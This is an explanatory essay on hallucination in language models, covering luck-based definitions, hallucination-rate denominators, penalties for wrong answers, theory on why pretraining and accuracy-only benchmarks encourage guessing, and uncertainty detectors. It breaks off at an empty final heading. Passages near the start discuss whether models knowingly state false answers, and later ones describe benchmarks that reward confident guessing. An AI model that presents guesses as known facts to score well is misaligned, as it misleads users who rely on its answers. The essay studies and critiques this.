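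Part of Alexander's argument is that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish incorrect ones, so the best strategy is always to guess. That is true of tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, but not of pretraining, where the penalty is −log p and p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the next item in a text is a stranger's birthday. If the network spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the penalty is about 5.9 whatever the date turns out to be. If it puts 90% on 10 September and spreads the rest evenly, the penalty is 0.1 when that date is right and 8.2 when it is wrong. The average is about 8.2, because the date is nearly always wrong. Pretraining therefore penalizes overconfidence, and the network learns to spread its probability. A program then draws one date, and the resulting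 sentence no longer shows how uncertain the network was.

Alexander also writes that when researchers observe a model in the middle of a hallucination, it "activates features related to deception", and that this suggests "the AI knows what it's doing". The essay does not describe the experiments or name the models. Ferrando and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that a model can register that a name is unfamiliar. To deceive, it would also have to represent its answer as probably wrong and present it as right anyway. Features that researchers associate with deception might also be active during fiction or role play. A better test would be to suppress those features and see whether the model stops inventing answers.

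The Karpathy example also counts against treating all hallucinations as knowing guesses, because in it the network responded as if it had an answer. Alexander planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" but dropped the title because a model that answers "John Smith" is not hiding a better answer. The final title fits cases where the network internally represents the answer as unknown but gives one anyway. Engineers can hope to train that behavior away, but answers that the network treats as known will be harder to catch.

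### Asking whether the match was luck

Philosophers use the term "veridical hallucination" for an experience that matches the scene in front of a person by accident. In a 1980 paper, David Lewis imagined a wizard whose spell makes an onlooker hallucinate at random. By chance, the hallucination exactly matches the scene, which is mainly the wizard casting the spell. The wizard is part of the scene, so the scene causes the experience, but the onlooker still does not see the wizard.

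Lewis's explanation was that seeing requires the experience to depend on the scene. If someone really sees the wizard, a different hat would change the experience to match, whereas the spell would produce the same experience whatever the hat. The mechanism matters less. Lewis accepted that a person with an artificial eye sees, as long as the experience depends on the scene in the right way. We can therefore apply the same idea to a machine without first deciding whether it perceives anything.

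The theory of knowledge has similar cases. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The man forms a true belief but doesn't know what time it is. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that good evidence does not remove the problem. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. Smith's belief is true and well supported, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge.

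One test for luck is whether the answer would have changed if the fact had been different. If the stranger had been born on 3 May, the model would still have output "10 September". If Einstein had been born on another day, encyclopaedias would give that day, and a model trained on them would repeat it. By this standard, the correct answer about the stranger is a hallucination and the correct answer about Einstein is not.

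An answer can also be true by luck when the model recalls it from accurate sources. A model whose training data end in 2019 will name Donald Trump as the president of the United States. That answer was false in 2022 and is true in December 2026, although the model has not changed. The patterns that mark familiar names would presumably be active in such a case, so they could not show that the answer was true by luck.

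The table compares the standards on four outputs, some true and some false. It leaves out the view that every output is a hallucination, which would give "yes" in every row.

| Output | Hallucination if it must be false? | Hallucination if it only has to lack support in a supplied document? | Hallucination if it may be false or true by luck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct guess at a birthday that the biography omits | No | Yes | Yes |
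| "Jean-Claude Juncker", from an article about "Mr Juncker" | No | Yes | No |
| "Donald Trump is president", in December 2026, from data ending in 2019 | No | Does not apply, as there is no document | Yes |
| A wrong birthday copied from a misprint in the biography | Yes for OpenAI, no for Rathkopf | No | Yes |

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies these ideas to language models that take a correct action but explain it incorrectly. It classes such successes as epistemic luck, a term from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. It also uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between a performance that merely succeeds and one that succeeds through competence. For example, an archer's shot merely succeeds if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back towards the target.

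A bad explanation is only weak evidence that a correct answer was lucky, though. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they stay upright. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one. The explanation was wrong, but the answer was not lucky, because the same method would have given correct totals for other numbers.

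Testing for luck is easiest when the answer is supposed to come from a document. A tester can change the date in the biography and see whether the date in the summary changes too. Cao and colleagues built a detector on a related idea. It compares the probability of a name in the summary under a model that isn't given the article with its probability under one that is. If the article does little to make the name more likely, the name is more likely to be false. Combined with a check on whether the name appears in the article, the detector correctly judged whether entities were true 91% of the time, compared with 81% for the check alone. "Jean-Claude" should do well on this test, because an article about a Mr Juncker at the European Parliament makes that first name far more likely.

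When a model answers from memory, a tester can't change the stranger's date of birth and retrain the model, but can ask about many similar people whose birthdays are on record and measure how often the model is right. Asking the model the same question several times can also show that it is guessing, as it did with Kalai's birthday.

Luck also comes in degrees. If the stranger's name is Noel, a guess of 25 December has a better chance than 1 in 365 but is still probably wrong. The odds are better because some parents choose the name for a child born at Christmas. Anyone who uses luck as a standard has to decide how good the odds must be before a correct answer no longer counts as lucky.

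Testing whether the model would have answered differently if the fact had been different can also give the wrong result. Suppose the model says that the stranger was not born on 29 February. It would have said the same thing if the stranger had been born on that day, so the answer fails the test. But the answer would be right for about 1,460 of every 1,461 strangers, and few users would call it a hallucination. Pritchard's own account of luck handles this case better, because it depends on whether the same way of forming a belief could easily have led to a false one. Someone judging a model's outputs can apply this account by checking how often the model is right when it answers similar questions in the same way.

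## Measuring error rates and deciding when a model should decline to answer

A tester can ask a model many similar questions and count the right answers, the wrong answers and the questions the model declines. Testers calculate a "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by a denominator, but they use different denominators.

### Three rates from one count

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 55, getting 50 right and 5 wrong, and replies "I don't know" to the other 45.

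| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40% | 5% |
| Questions attempted | 40% | 9% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 100% | 10% |

Someone who wants to know how many false statements a model will produce on a large batch of questions needs the error rate over all questions. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate over attempted questions. The error rate over questions not answered correctly describes what a model does when it fails to find the right answer. Model A always guesses, and Model B usually declines.

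The last rate can get worse when a model gets better. Suppose B learns the right answers to 10 of the 45 questions it declined. It still makes five errors, but the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 50 to 40, so its rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. If A halved its errors from 40 to 20 and still never declined, its rate would stay at 100%.

All these figures are also uncertain because the test is small. If the 55 questions B attempted are a random sample of those it would attempt, its true error rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

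Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use the last of the three denominators. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and their benchmark had 6,000 hard factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. A grading model sorts the answers into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, and then

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

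By this measure, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, on its high setting, had 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, against 39% for GPT-5, and the choice of denominator matters a great deal when accuracy differs so much. The published figures imply that Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. If we leave out partially correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong and about 56% of GPT-5's, so a user had about the same reason to doubt an answer from either model. Haiku's advantage was that it declined most of the questions it could not answer.

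### Choosing a penalty for wrong answers

A tester who wants a single score can give one point for each right answer and none for declining, and subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. On the 100-question test, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 50 − 5L.

| Penalty L | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | −60 | 35 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the score is the number of right answers, and A scores higher. The two models tie when the penalty L is 2/7 (about 0.29), and B scores higher at any larger penalty. So anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a third as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer B.

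In OpenAI's post on its hallucination research, Kalai and colleagues report results for a real pair of this kind. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put the older model slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. Subtracting only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

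The penalty also determines when a model should answer at all. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, while declining earns nothing. Answering therefore pays only when p is above the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess at the stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes "I don't know" the better reply. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even that guess is worth making.

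### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues build on this arithmetic in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). Their explanation has two parts, one about pretraining and one about what follows it.

The part about pretraining compares generating statements with judging them. The judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is to sort true statements from false ones in a large set of plausible statements, such as claims about people's birthdays. Half of the set comes from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half is randomly selected false statements. Any language model can do this task because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid only if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements.

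The theorem links the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. When the last two terms are small, a model that sorts 10% of the pile wrongly must generate false statements at least about 20% of the time.

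A model can sort wrongly by accepting false statements or by rejecting true ones, and both lead to errors when it writes:

- Suppose it accepts k of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a probability above k/|E|, which is exactly the share of false statements that it accepted.
- Suppose it rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If δ is small, about a tenth of what the model writes must also consist of statements below the cut-off. True statements can account for very little of that tenth, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must be false.

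The factor of 2 arises because each half of the pile contributes only half of the sorting errors.

δ is the gap between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. A small δ is a weaker property than calibration in the usual sense, because it concerns only one cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down could lower the average penalty, so training would not have settled there. The theorem needs this term because some models never make errors, such as one that always outputs "I don't know". Pretraining would not produce that model because it predicts text very poorly.

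### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is most useful for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model that has not seen it can't tell true claims about it from false ones. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

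The birthdays that the model saw only once help estimate how many it never saw, and are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The estimate uses a method that Alan Turing devised for working out how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in a sample of text belong to people mentioned only once, then roughly a fifth of the birthdays in the next batch of text will belong to people the sample did not mention. The model has no information about those people, but it states birthdays for them anyway because it imitates text in which people state birthdays.

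The full result subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples, the two middle terms take off about 2 percentage points, so the 20% becomes 18%, less δ. With a million examples they take off more than 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker.

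The proof assumes that the facts are independent and random, and that people ask about them as often as the training text mentions them. Birthdays nearly meet the first condition, but most facts in medicine or law do not, because a model can often infer them from other facts. The proof therefore does not justify applying the 20% rule to them.

Errors can also arise when a model cannot represent a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of" in both cases. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A better model avoids this sort of error. In ten trials asking how many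 Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Why later training keeps the guesses

The second part of the explanation is that most tests discourage developers from training models to decline. When errors carry no penalty, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when uncertain. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give that response partial credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing a hallucination.

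A model with a search engine still has an incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting it doesn't know.

This part of the argument depends on how developers behave. OpenAI's post acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They lead to hallucinations only if developers train models to score well on them or use the scores to choose between versions of a model. Developers very plausibly do this, given how prominently companies advertise benchmark results, but the mathematics cannot establish that they do.

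Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of established tests and stating the new scoring in the instructions (an open rubric). They do not think that adding more hallucination tests will solve the problem, because hundreds of tests that reward guessing would outweigh a few new ones. Under the new scoring, the model might be instructed to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points, a right one gains one point, and "I don't know" scores zero. Some human exams already work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine.

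Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. A model tuned for a penalty of 1 will answer questions on which it is 60% confident, and will lose points on a test with a hidden penalty of 9. No model can be best at every hidden penalty unless it is always right, but a single model can adjust to a stated one. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by raising the penalty and seeing whether the model declines more questions and gets fewer wrong. The model need not report a percentage, which avoids odd sentences such as one expressing 1/365 certainty about a birthday.

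The *Nature* article tests open rubrics on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models, and finds the models overconfident. Overconfidence limits what an open rubric can achieve, because the rubric gives the model the correct threshold but the model also needs an accurate estimate of its own chances of being right. Suppose the stated penalty is 3 and a model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Each one earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model would score higher by declining to answer.

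Someone also has to set the penalty for wrong answers. Ideally it would reflect the harm they do, but that harm differs between a pub quiz and a question about a drug dose, and a general test has to serve both. Kalai and colleagues accept that the chosen thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary. This is a smaller defect than it sounds, because the usual practice of scoring by accuracy effectively sets the penalty at zero, which is right for almost no one.

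### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Two papers from 2024 argue that no language model can avoid hallucinating. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define a hallucination as any output that differs from the correct one, and use a technique from the theory of computation called diagonalisation. They list the models in some family as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and all possible questions as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to q₁ differs from M₁'s output, the answer to q₂ differs from the outputs of both M₁ and M₂, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many questions, no matter how its developers trained it.

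The proof is sound, but its correct answers are constructed specifically so that every model on the list fails. It does not follow that the models must fail in the same way on the facts of chemistry or history. Xu and colleagues also discuss tasks that are hard in practice, such as problems that take an enormous amount of computing, where the limits are more realistic. The proof also treats "I don't know" as an error, because it differs from the correct answer. If declining does not count as hallucination, a model that declines every question never hallucinates and is therefore a counterexample.

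*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla) draws on a related result, Turing's proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A language model is a program, so it cannot answer all such questions correctly either. But it can avoid false answers. It could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if the program stops, "no" if it finds a proof that the program never will, and otherwise say that it does not know. The paper also argues that each stage of a model's work has a probability of error above zero, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter.

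Kalai and colleagues describe a less trivial model that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, such a model must have a large δ, so ordinary pretraining can't produce it directly. Later training or additional software would have to.

The inevitability proofs rule out a model that answers every question and is never wrong. A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid all errors by declining every question, but it would be useless. The proofs don't establish how many questions a model must decline to reach a given error rate, which a buyer would want to know.

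### What current models score

The best current evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 as the successor to the 2025 benchmark. It dropped questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. It still defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct. Its main measure, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer.

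Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest setting, leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The remaining 9% were partially correct or declined. Wrong answers therefore make up at most about 13% of its attempts, but about 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The benchmark's hallucination rate is this last figure, so it does not mean that more than half of the model's answers are false.

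Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, they must have answered no more than about 4% of all questions wrongly, which is at most a third of Fable's share. Fable has the higher net score because it gives more right answers, but a higher penalty for wrong answers could easily change the order. Fable's score would fall to about 43 at a penalty of 3, and to about −29 at a penalty of 9, which is worse than declining every question. This calculation is a little unfair to Fable, which might have declined more often if the instructions had stated such a penalty.

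The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%. In an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. These results are consistent with the point in OpenAI's post that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. A low rate by this definition therefore doesn't show that a model has broad knowledge.

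Models have also become less inclined to guess. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by four points at the same time, so the improvement did not come from declining questions that the older model would have got right. (Scores on the older version are not comparable with those on v1.1.)

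The test's questions are deliberately difficult, and the models have no search engine or other tools, so error rates in everyday use should be lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original questions, which might favour related models. The original grading rules are strict in some places and lenient in others. A model that gave a version number as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" would be marked wrong, but one that said it did not know who devised a thought experiment and then named two possible people would be counted as not attempting the question. Averages also hide differences between subjects. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a hospital and a law firm might reasonably have chosen different models.

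In the 2025 paper, Jackson and colleagues partly followed the spirit of an open rubric. They told each model that admitting it didn't know was better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. They acknowledged another weakness: a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. They suggested that a future version could halve the penalty, so that a model answering everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0. The leading score is now 67, so declining everything is much less competitive.

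At least one general ranking now also penalizes guessing, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and the share of non-correct responses that are not hallucinations makes up another 5%. But the choice of denominator is a problem here too, because a model's index can fall when the model learns more. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the right answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it used to decline. Its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to the index. Its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60% without any new errors, subtracting about 0.14. Dividing errors by all questions would avoid this problem.

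### Accuracy as a target for regulation

The European Union's data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and its AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Some legal scholars object that accuracy alone is a poor target and that pursuing it may make some harms worse. They worry that people will trust a more accurate system more and check it less.

A more accurate system can do more harm if its users check its answers much less often. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and its users check 80% of the answers and catch every error they check. Two errors get through. Developers then reduce the errors to 4, and users, impressed, check only 20% of the answers, so about three errors get through. If users checked half of the answers instead, two would get through, as before. These numbers are invented, and a regulator would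 need studies of real users to know which case is closer to the truth.

The scholars' other concerns would remain even if every answer were correct. A chatbot can steer a user towards a product or a political view by selecting which true statements to present. If millions of people put the same question to the same few systems, they may also come to look at it in the same way, which would reduce the variety of opinion. An error rate does not measure either effect. The scholars therefore want rules that also take account of how much more the system's makers know than its users, and of how easily informing people can become persuading them.

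Regulators should require developers to publish how many answers were right, partially right, wrong and declined, along with the instructions the model received. Anyone could then compute the error rate that suits their own use. Setting a maximum "hallucination rate" would encourage developers to choose the denominator that makes their rate look lowest. Accuracy matters, since a wrong drug dose can harm a patient, but requiring a minimum accuracy would reward models for guessing when they should decline to answer.

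## Judging a single answer by the model's own uncertainty

Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of its test questions wrongly, but a user can't tell from that average whether a particular answer is wrong. To judge that without looking the answer up, the user needs some sign of how uncertain the model was. Researchers have tried to estimate this uncertainty from the probabilities of the words, the confidence the model states, agreement among repeated answers, and activity inside the network.

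Researchers usually compare these signals by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. A signal can score well without being calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the signal orders the answers.

### Word probabilities

The network computes a probability for every token anyway, so this signal costs nothing extra. Multiplying the probabilities together would penalize long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

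p̄ = exp((1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens. The mean can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives a stranger's birthday, with nine tokens at 0.99 and the day itself at 0.1. The mean is 0.79, although the model would name a different day nine times out of ten.

A low probability can also overstate the model's uncertainty when the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

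Some companies do not release these probabilities. A developer can feed the finished answer to an open model and read off that model's probabilities, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the open model's uncertainty about the text.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also makes the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are right. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small models 22,267 factual questions before and after that training. Wrong answers with a mean probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. For Mistral-7B, their counts imply that 4% of answers in this range were wrong before the training and 25% after it. The chat format explains part of the increase, but in three models that they also tested without it, such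 errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before the training.

The link between an answer's probability and its correctness can even reverse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used an 8-billion-parameter model that can write out its reasoning before answering or skip that step. Answers to which the model gave a higher probability were more likely to be right when it skipped the reasoning, but more likely to be wrong when it wrote the reasoning out.

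### Stated confidence

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even through a chat window. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and give a percentage confidence for each answer. It graded the percentages with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a stated 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

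Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its percentages were either close to 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different abilities. The top two models are weak evidence for this, since their scores are equal to three decimal places. A human volunteer provides better evidence. The volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer could evidently tell good answers from doubtful ones.

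Small models are much worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also cites evidence that a model's stated confidence is largely separate from its internal signs of being right, so the model may contain better information about its reliability than it reports.

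### Semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked again, as OpenAI's example of three wrong birthdays for one person illustrated. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, changing only the random draw of tokens. They used ten answers.
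2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group.
3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p log p over the groups.

If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

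| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

This version needs only the text of the answers. A fuller version weights each group by the model's own probabilities, but the simple count did about as well in their tests.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

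For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the claim. This method also worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

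The grouping step also makes mistakes. Asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not imply the day, so the program put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable error.

### Repeated errors and lucky guesses

Ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed to detect only "confabulations", by which they meant wrong answers that change with the random draw. (Confusingly, Kim and colleagues use the same word for wrong answers that recur however the question is phrased.)

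Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. If a model gives ten different birthdays for a stranger, the entropy is 2.30 even if the date shown to the user happens to be right. In an AUROC test, high entropy on a correct answer counts against the method, but someone who regards a lucky guess as a hallucination would count it as a success.

The frequency of repeated errors depends on the model and on which errors researchers count. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of a small Llama 3 model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. Huang and colleagues found that 68.4% of errors kept recurring, but they looked only at errors to which the model had given a very high probability. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, but at least as many repeated errors.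 Althoubi reports that semantic entropy in that work had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that were the same in all fifteen samples.

Common misconceptions can lead a model to repeat the same error, because they appear many times in its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy reached only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built from such misconceptions.

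Huang and colleagues report a worse result, with the score falling from 0.78 before assistant training to 0.51 after it. Assistant training doesn't always lead to such a low score, because Farquhar and colleagues also tested models with this training and got 0.79. The newer experiment sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes answers agree more and may explain some of the difference.

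Agreement has also become less informative because strong models give the same answer nearly every time. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer five times out of five on 93% of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. It was right 97% of the time on the first try, so there were few errors to find. On harder questions, agreement can be badly misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That figure is approximate because the runs came from students on a course who did not record the exact model version.

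Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same problem are more likely to match when the model writes out its reasoning first. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and it rose in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five tests. But the model also made far fewer errors when it reasoned, so users were still better off overall.

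For reasoning models, combining the model's stated confidence with the share of its sampled answers that agree works better than drawing more samples for either signal alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) averaged the two signals in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*.

| Signal (AUROC) | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
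| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 8 answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, 2 answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

These are averages over three medium-sized open models. In law, the combined signal reached only 0.65 with two answers.

### Errors made with high certainty

To rule out errors caused by a model never having learned the truth, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, chose questions that a model had answered correctly six times in a row. They then put a short preamble before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers changed from right to wrong. For these, the researchers measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the cut-off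 that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

Assistant training made the errors look more certain here too. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.9 for about a fifth of the assistant version's errors. Many of the same questions drew high-certainty errors again when the researchers replaced the child in the prompt with two students preparing for a test. For the assistant version on trivia questions, the overlap was 36%, against 8% expected by chance.

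The percentages describe errors on questions that the model could answer, so they are not the rate of confident errors in everyday use. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range of 9% to 43%. It also checked whether the models knew the correct answers by adjusting their internal activity towards those answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors where the earlier test had indicated knowledge, but less than 8% of the others.

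Rephrasing a prompt may catch some errors that resampling misses. Resampling changes only the random draw, but these models' answers also depended on the prompt, since they had answered correctly without the preamble.

### Probes that read internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, much as researchers found patterns marking known and unknown names. At a chosen layer and token, this activity is a long list of numbers h. As *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) sets out, a linear probe computes

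P(hallucination) = σ(w · h)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Engineers find the weights w from answers that people have already marked right or wrong. The probe can run before the model writes anything or after it has finished, and it needs only one answer.

Probes do very well on questions like those they were trained on. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), they scored from 0.90 on TruthfulQA to above 0.99 on an easier test, and beat methods based on repeated sampling. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can therefore learn to recognize misconceptions.

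However, the probe may have learned something else about the test, such as the type of task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined a popular collection that mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions written from structured data. One model hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions but in only about half of the other outputs. A "detector" they wrote to flag every description and nothing else scored 0.71, about the same as an established probe at 0.70. When they trained their own linear probe on this collection and tested it on a different set of questions, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

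A probe normally requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by having a separate open model read the text and probing that model instead. The method scored 0.89 on the same mixed collection. Scoring the three kinds of task separately and averaging the results removes some of the advantage that Dubanowska and colleagues exposed, and gives 0.86.

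### Conformal factuality

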